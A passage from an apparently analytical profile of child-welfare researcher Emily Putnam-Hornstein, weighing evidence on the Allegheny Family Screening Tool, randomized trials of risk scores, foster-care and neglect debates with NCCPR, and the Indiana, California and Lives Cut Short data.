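β₂ measures the tool's effect only if the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. That assumption would fail if there was another effort to reduce disparities at about the same time, or if an outside change affected one group more, such as the opioid crisis, which hit mainly White communities. The researchers found no consistent trend in the gap before the launch, which supports the assumption. But their year-by-year results show that the overall screening gap fell sharply in 2016 and then partly rebounded. The improvement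 lasted among the highest-scoring referrals, where the default is to investigate.

They used a stronger design for removals, shown in the last row of the table. Their comparison group was allegations of abuse, which the county must investigate whatever the score. Using this comparison subtracts any change in racial disparities across the whole agency. The estimated drop of 1.7 points is nearly half the original gap, but it is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. A 95 percent confidence interval would run from a drop of about 3.5 points to no change.

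NCCPR (2019), an advocacy group that opposes needless removals, objected that a county can reduce racial disparities by drawing in more White children instead of fewer children of color. The later data mostly do not show this. With no controls, the share of Black referrals that the hotline investigated fell by about 4 percentage points, while the White share barely changed. Removals fell by about 1.4 points for Black referrals and rose by about half a point for White ones. The objection fits better for referrals with the highest risk scores, where the tool increased investigations.

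The researchers also examined whether decisions had improved for each group. They counted a referral as a missed case if the hotline screened it out and a child named in it entered foster care within six months. Missed cases fell from 1.5 to 1.2 percent of White referrals and from 3.0 to 2.7 percent of Black referrals. Unsubstantiated investigations fell by 18 percent in both groups. These measures depend on officials' judgments, so they will not persuade anyone who distrusts removal as a measure of danger. The researchers acknowledge that removals may involve error and bias, but argue that the tool probably did not change how often this happens.

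Two of the three authors designed the AFST. They disclose this, along with their continuing work for the county and their interests in Social Data Analytics Ltd, which does consulting work. People with no stake in the tool need to confirm the result.

The finding by Rittenhouse and colleagues is compatible with the ACLU's. They studied whether investigation rates became less unequal after the tool's launch, while the ACLU examined whether the tool could produce unequal rates at all. A screening gap of more than 7 points remained after the launch. The evidence favors the designers on the narrower claim that the AFST did not make disparities worse.

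### Effects on workers' decisions

An accurate score helps only if it improves people's decisions. The best evidence on whether it does comes from Grimon and Mills's randomized trial in Colorado, which ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Teams of about five workers met to decide which referrals to investigate, and they could see the score only for randomly chosen households.

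Children in the first group had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injury, a drop of about 0.03 per child from an average of 0.17 (*p* = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). All six kinds became less common, but none of the declines was significant on its own at the 5 percent level. The researchers had registered the six measures in advance, but not the way of combining them. These results are encouraging evidence that scores can prevent harm, but a second trial could easily find a much smaller effect.

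The trial provides less evidence about race. Gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others appeared to shrink by half or more, but the latest version of the paper, from February 2026, reports that these reductions are not statistically distinguishable from zero. An earlier version reported a highly significant result because of a problem with a software command. Only 170 of the children were Black. Workers who could see the scores investigated far fewer of the Black children with below-median scores than workers who could not, but the smallest group in this comparison had only 23 children.

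Surprisingly, the teams did not investigate more families overall, or more high-scoring families. Grimon and Mills think the score spared workers from searching through family history and left them more time to consider the current allegation and what had changed at home. Their analysis of the teams' notes supports this explanation, but this evidence is weaker than the evidence for the trial's main results.

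Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed recordings of 41 meetings from Douglas County's separate trial for *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* The meetings covered 207 referrals, some with scores, and the researchers found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. Workers accepted scores that matched their own view and ignored those in the middle of the range. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score conflicted with their view, they usually explained it away, often by saying that the tool used only information about the family's past. They were partly right, because the Douglas County model did not use the current allegation.

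The recordings date from soon after the tool's introduction, when workers had little training in what the scores meant, so their habits may have changed since. But a larger study, Haim and Vaithianathan's *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (2026), also found small effects. It used a software accident in a western county that let teams see scores in the morning but not in the afternoon. In about 130,000 observations, access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk referrals but not of higher-risk ones, and the effects faded over time.

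Letting workers disagree with a score also has benefits. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research finding that when a technical fault made the AFST display some wrong scores, screeners were less likely to follow the wrong ones. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers who could see a score did better than they would have under a rule requiring them to investigate every high-scoring family. In Allegheny, however, the default to investigate seems to have produced much of the fall in disparities. A default may make decisions more consistent, but it may also push workers to investigate families they had good reason to leave alone.

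Other studies examine risk scores that agencies use after an investigation has begun. Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, compared about a million investigations before and after 121 counties in eight states adopted such tools. Nearly all the counties used a commercial product called Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, so the study is not a test of Putnam-Hornstein's models. The share of investigations that confirmed maltreatment fell by 0.8 percentage points both overall and for Black children, and by 1.2 points for Hispanic children. It rose by 2.1 points for the tenth of children at highest risk, who were more likely than others to come from families on public assistance. These results support the critics' concerns about poverty more than their concerns about race. Eiermann found no sign that the tools reduced repeat maltreatment.

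A newer randomized trial, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo's *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (2026), had more favorable results. It covered 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where investigation supervisors received a score alongside the usual records. Later maltreatment referrals fell, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial disparities. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk. The fall in later referrals is some evidence that the children were safer, though critics who want fewer removals would not count the extra placements as a success.

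### Consent and independent review

Families do not choose to have a hotline score them, and many never find out that it did. Grimon and Mills note that parents often don't know about a referral that the agency screened out. Parents who don't know about a score cannot correct errors in it. Youth Today reported that Allegheny County took a baby into custody after she arrived at a hospital severely dehydrated and malnourished. Her parents, who have disabilities, and their lawyer believe the AFST may have flagged the couple because of those disabilities. Neither the county nor the designers has explained which variables the tool may have used to assess them. The baby's condition alone was reason enough for concern, but the parents have no way of knowing whether a score also influenced the county's decision.

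Allegheny has been more open than many agencies. The Center for Health Journalism reported in 2019 that the county let the public review its formula, while Illinois had canceled a contract with two firms partly because their algorithms were proprietary. The Colorado trial county publishes the full list of possible inputs but, under an agreement with the designers, does not disclose which ones the model uses.

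Putnam-Hornstein also co-wrote *Toward algorithmic accountability in public services* (2019), a qualitative study of how affected communities see algorithmic decisions in child welfare. The ACLU cites the study. Such research can help an agency design and explain a tool, but it does not replace consent. The study also appeared almost three years after the AFST went live.

There is still little independent evidence. Allegheny County commissioned researchers at Stanford to evaluate the first version of its tool, and two outside reviewers commented on drafts, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The Stanford researchers found some gains in accuracy but had only 17 months of follow-up. Grimon and Mills did not design the tool they tested, although Vaithianathan's center supplied the scores and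 the random assignments, and their trial belongs to a research program that she and Putnam-Hornstein lead. The team that recorded the Douglas County meetings did not help build the tool used there, and it found the least effect on decisions. The ACLU is independent of the designers but campaigns on the issue. Outside researchers can ask Allegheny County for the data behind the 2026 disparities study, which would let them check the study's most contested result.

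## The UNC professorship, present roles and child welfare policy

Putnam-Hornstein became the John A. Tate Distinguished Professor for Children in Need at UNC on 1 July 2020. The businessman Jack Tate and his friends endowed the chair in memory of Tate's father. Tate had worked to improve services for children and families. Gary Bowen, then dean of the School of Social Work, wanted the school to do more data science. He called Putnam-Hornstein's skills in data management and predictive modeling "particularly timely and attractive".

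By the time she arrived, according to the UNC School of Social Work, she and Paul Lanier, an associate professor there, had begun working with the state on a North Carolina Children's Data Network modeled on the California one. It probably never became a separate organization, since neither Putnam-Hornstein's CV of January 2023 nor Lanier's *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) lists a post or grant connected with it. UNC already had linked data on North Carolina families, which may have reduced the need for a new network. The school's *Creating Indicators and Improving Outcomes* describes how Dean Duncan, a research professor, linked records across public programs and, in the early 2000s, helped add county child welfare figures to a public website.

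### Present roles and honors

Putnam-Hornstein gave up her tenured post at USC when she moved to UNC, but stayed on as a Distinguished Scholar, a voluntary faculty appointment. She also remained co-director of the Children's Data Network and a research specialist at Berkeley. The latest dated source for her USC and Berkeley posts is an article Matthew Smith wrote for UNC in late 2023. In April 2026 she signed *Child Maltreatment Fatalities*, a message to a research mailing list, as a UNC professor, and also listed the Children's Data Network and Lives Cut Short, a project on child deaths. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, gave her UNC title in *Clarity on the Clearinghouse*, its program for a panel she joined on 25 June 2026.

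| Role | Latest dated source |
| --- | --- |
| Tate Distinguished Professor, UNC | June 2026 |
| Faculty co-director, Children's Data Network | April 2026 for the affiliation, late 2023 for the title |
| Co-leader, Lives Cut Short | April 2026 |
| Distinguished Scholar, USC | Late 2023 |
| Research specialist, California Child Welfare Indicators Project, Berkeley | Late 2023 |
| Director, Family & Child Resource Program, UNC | January 2023 |

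The USC and Berkeley posts are probably current, since she has held both for years. An undated Life Course Centre profile also lists her as Director of Policy Practice at UNC's School of Social Work. Her CV lists a $125,000 contract to give Allegheny County technical and statistical support from July 2020 to June 2025.

The American Academy of Social Work and Social Welfare chose her as one of eight fellows in its class of 2024. She received the Commissioner's Award from the federal Children's Bureau in 2014 and the Forsythe Award for Child Welfare Leadership from an association of public child welfare administrators in 2015.

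### Research on contact, prevention and neglect

Three of her studies from 2021 and 2022 address questions she also takes up in her policy writing. *Cumulative rates of child protection involvement and terminations of parental rights in a California birth cohort* (2021) examined how many children in one birth cohort ever had contact with the child protection system. It also counted terminations of parental rights, in which a court permanently ends the legal tie between parent and child.

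Many more children are involved with the child welfare system at some point during childhood than in any one year. About 407,000 children in the United States were in out-of-home care in 2020. *Child Welfare Involvement and Intergenerational Poverty*, by Thomas, Berger and colleagues, cites estimates that 5.9 percent of children spend time in such care before they turn 18 and that 37.4 percent have some involvement with the system. In a 2021 letter, Putnam-Hornstein and three co-authors called contact with the system "pervasive" but questioned whether recent estimates of it were correct.

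*Engaging families in voluntary prevention services to reduce future child abuse and neglect* (2021) reported on a randomized trial. Random assignment is especially useful here because parents who accept voluntary help may already differ from those who refuse it, so different outcomes in the two groups might not be effects of the service. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation gave Putnam-Hornstein and her co-author John Prindle $165,000 to evaluate a prevention program called NRN, and this trial was probably that evaluation.

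The 2022 study *What does child protective services investigate as neglect?* was a content analysis of what agencies were treating as neglect in a population-based sample of investigations. Putnam-Hornstein had already criticized the category in November 2020, when she and Rebecca Rebbe used the title of a talk to say that "neglect" should be dropped from a modern child welfare system. She presumably meant the label and not the concern behind it, because she has since defended removing children from homes where they suffer chronic maltreatment.

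### The 2021 policy papers and abolition

Putnam-Hornstein wrote the AEI paper *What child protection is for* (2021) with AEI senior fellow Naomi Schaefer Riley and the researchers Brett Drake and Sarah Font. It is easy to confuse with another AEI paper from the same year that drew sharp criticism.

In October 2021 the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR) attacked Putnam-Hornstein for backing a proposal to let officials check on some children before renewing their families' public benefits. If a child was not attending school and had not recently seen a medical professional, officials could require the parents to show in person that the child was well. NCCPR names Font as lead author of the paper containing the proposal, and lists Elizabeth Bartholet and Cassie Statuto Bevan among those who wrote or signed it. Neither Bartholet nor Bevan is an author of *What child protection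 is for*. The paper was probably Font's *What Lessons Can the Child Welfare System Take from the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, which the American Enterprise Institute had released by 22 January 2021.

Her part in the proposal was probably small. NCCPR acknowledges that the paper describes her as a co-author in one place and a co-signer in another, and her CV does not list the paper. It is fair to say she endorsed the proposal, but there is too little evidence to say she wrote it.

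The proposal responded to a real problem, as hotlines received fewer reports once teachers stopped seeing children in person. NCCPR objected that it would put poor families under extra surveillance. That is correct, since a rich child who missed school and never saw a doctor would face no such check. The JTG Foundation's *Pandemic provides lessons for child welfare system* raised a similar concern about many of the paper's suggestions. But NCCPR also called the proposal "automatic" and "mandatory", though the passage it quoted said only that renewal appointments "could require" a check.

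The same post criticized Putnam-Hornstein's view of abolition, a movement to replace the child protection system with other kinds of help for families. One of her slides read, "We are not going to 'abolish' the child protection system." In an email to NCCPR, she also wrote that the idea of turning mandated reporters (teachers, doctors and others legally required to report suspected maltreatment) into "mandatory supporters" was "totally laughable" and not how the system was designed.

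NCCPR replied that the slogan, from the activist Joyce McMillan, stands for a specific policy of ending the legal duty to report and giving these professionals ways to help families directly. Putnam-Hornstein's remark about the system's design does not answer that, because the policy is meant to change the design.

NCCPR's *Race, class and child welfare* (2025) argues that false reports take up time that workers need for children in real danger. It notes that New York City substantiates 22.7 percent of all reports and only 6.7 percent of anonymous ones. Putnam-Hornstein's own dissertation offers a better reply, because it found that children whose referrals were ruled unfounded still died of injuries at more than twice the rate of unreported children. An unsubstantiated report may therefore concern a child in danger, though this does not show that the investigation helped.

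### Foster care, poverty and neglect

Putnam-Hornstein made her fullest defense of foster care in a June 2026 article with Font for the CT Mirror. They began with deaths in Connecticut, including that of a four-year-old whose family had been reported 13 times. They argued that a decade of hostility to foster care had made caseworkers and courts too reluctant to use it.

Font and Putnam-Hornstein were answering critics on the right as well as the left. In *Reclaiming Foster Care*, a report for the America First Policy Institute, Logan (2025) argues that most removals stem from poverty or parenting differences and that federal funding rewards foster placements. The two replied that caseworkers have an incentive to leave children at home, because removing a child takes far more time and makes the agency liable for what happens to the child in its care.

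They also pointed out that fewer than 2 percent of the roughly 7.7 million children referred in 2024 entered foster care. The share would be about 2.3 percent based on NCCPR's figure of at least 179,000 removals a year. The low share does not show that the removals were justified, because the total includes millions of children who were never serious candidates for foster care.

The argument about poverty is harder to settle. Font and Putnam-Hornstein called it "demonstrably untrue" that agencies take children from loving homes because they confuse poverty with neglect. NCCPR cites three studies finding that 30 percent of foster children could be at home if their families had adequate housing. It adds that money is often the remedy even when a family has other problems. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Income Support Helps Families Meet Children's Needs and Reduces Child Welfare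 Involvement* reviews research on several income programs and finds that they protect most strongly against neglect.

If the housing studies are right, "demonstrably untrue" is too strong. But the income research does not prove that agencies mistake poverty for neglect. Extra money may instead prevent real neglect by relieving hardship. The Center for the Study of Social Policy's *Systemically Neglected* (2025) takes roughly this view and blames racism in housing, employment and public benefits for conditions that produce neglect. The legal scholar Josh Gupta-Kagan argues in *Distinguishing Family Poverty from Child Neglect* (2024) that the law does little to separate poverty from neglect.

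Drake and NCCPR also disagree about how dangerous neglect is. Drake has noted that 76.4 percent of maltreatment deaths involve neglect. NCCPR replied that there were 1,252 such deaths in 2023 and 377,742 children with substantiated neglect, or about one death for every 300 children. Drake's figure shows that preventing deaths requires attention to neglect, but a typical neglect case could still be less dangerous than a typical abuse case. Putnam-Hornstein's dissertation suggests that it is, since the risk of injury death was much higher after a referral for physical abuse than after one for neglect.

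### Whether foster care helps children

Font and Putnam-Hornstein called the claim that foster care causes poor outcomes "discredited". They cited recent studies in which children placed in care, even those who later went home, did better than comparable children who were never removed. NCCPR says several rigorous studies found the opposite in typical cases. Drake, who often writes with both women, has been more cautious. In the summary NCCPR was answering, he called the research "limited" and "mixed", though he said most well-controlled studies did not find harm.

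Foster children will usually do worse than other children even if foster care helps them, because agencies remove the children who seem to be in the most danger. A fair test therefore has to compare children whose removal was a close call, and its result may not apply to severe cases in which almost any caseworker would remove the child.

NCCPR also notes that in at least one favorable study, the children improved after they had returned to their parents. It concludes that being back with their families, not foster care, helped them. That doesn't follow, because the children in the comparison group had been with their families all along. The period in care may have given parents time or a reason to change. The study is still some evidence against the view that the benefit comes from living in a foster home.

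Font and Putnam-Hornstein also cited surveys of foster children. In one, more than 80 percent said that foster care had been helpful, and in other large studies between half and two-thirds said they were lucky to have been placed. These answers are good evidence that foster care is not uniformly harmful, but weaker evidence about its effects, since the children cannot know how they would have fared at home. NCCPR accepts that some of them needed to leave home, but points to others' accounts of trauma and to research finding high rates of abuse in foster care.

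### Indiana and California

A state can have fewer children in foster care because families are safer or because officials have become slower to act. Putnam-Hornstein, Font and Drake (2025), in *A Reality Check on Family First*, tried to work out which had happened in Indiana. In May 2024 David Reed, the state's deputy director of child welfare services, told a Senate committee that a federal prevention law and related family services had cut the foster care caseload by half while improving safety. The researchers compared 2017, before the law, with 2023:

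| Indiana | 2017 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hotline referrals | 168,919 | 172,077 |
| Share screened in | 75.0% | 57.9% |
| Foster care entries | 12,826 | 6,212 |

Referrals had not fallen, so there was no sign that people suspected less maltreatment. Fewer children were receiving services at home, and the decline in foster care had begun before the law took effect. The main program Reed credited had no significant effect on removals and reduced repeat maltreatment by only about 4 percent.

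The researchers concluded that Indiana had probably raised its threshold for acting. If hotline staff had only stopped sending investigators on weak referrals, a larger share of the remaining cases should have been substantiated. But the number of substantiated victims fell by about 30 percent, while the table implies that screened-in referrals fell by only about 21 percent, so the substantiated share probably fell. This is strong evidence against Reed's explanation. It does not show that more children were hurt, because some of the earlier investigations and removals may have been unnecessary.

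They also disputed Reed's claim that the racial disparity in foster care entries had fallen by 66.9 percent. Reed had measured the disparity by subtracting the White rate from the Black rate. If removals fell from 10 to 1 per 1,000 Black children and from 1 to 0.1 per 1,000 White children, that difference would shrink by 90 percent, but Black children would still be ten times as likely to be removed. Indiana's disparity fell by only about 12 percent when measured as the ratio of the two rates.

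Both measures are useful, because the difference shows how many fewer Black children are removed. Putnam-Hornstein's 2026 study of the AFST also reported differences, but the screening gap it examined narrowed by both measures.

Kelley Fong, a sociologist at the University of California, Irvine, writes in *How California reduced foster care without risking kids* (2026) that the state has about 18,000 fewer children in foster care than five years earlier, a drop of 32 percent, and that Los Angeles County has halved its number. Fong calls the supposed trade-off between reducing foster care and keeping children safe a "false choice".

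Fewer entries into foster care probably explain most of California's decline. According to the California Child Welfare Indicators Project's *Key Child Welfare Indicators* (2026), half of the children who enter care return home within 24 months. Between the 2014–15 and 2022–23 entry groups, the shares of children who were home and who were still in care after 18 months changed by only a few percentage points, so faster exits cannot account for much of the decline.

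The lower numbers are compatible with Fong's view but do not prove it. Official rates of repeat maltreatment would not settle the question either, because they fall automatically when an agency substantiates fewer cases. A better test would use injuries and deaths recorded by hospitals and coroners.

### Lives Cut Short

National death counts have not settled the argument about safety. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Child Protective Services Have Failed Children* reports that the number of children in foster care fell by nearly 16 percent in recent years while the reported death rate from maltreatment rose by almost 18 percent. But Marie Cohen's *Child Maltreatment 2024* attributes a 10 percent fall in the number of reported deaths in 2024 to changes in policy and practice and to reporting problems. Such factors could also make reported deaths rise when actual deaths have not.

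Cohen wrote that analysis for Lives Cut Short, a project Putnam-Hornstein leads with Font. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) and UNC launched the project in May 2024 to document maltreatment deaths and press states to release more information about them, according to AEI's *Lives Cut Short*. Governing reported that maltreatment kills an estimated 2,000 American children each year, more than cancer does.

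The project collects news articles, state reports and medical examiners' findings. In April 2026 Putnam-Hornstein said it was using a large language model to categorize nearly 5,000 deaths from 2022 onward. The model identifies the kind of maltreatment, the people involved and known risk factors such as drug use or domestic violence. Users can read a short explanation of each classification.

This should make it easier to study rare events, such as deaths in foster care. But a database of deaths has no comparison group. Even if half of the families in it had a history of drug use, that would not show how much drug use raises the risk, because the database omits families with the same history whose children survived. Putnam-Hornstein's dissertation avoided this problem by following every child born in California over eight years.
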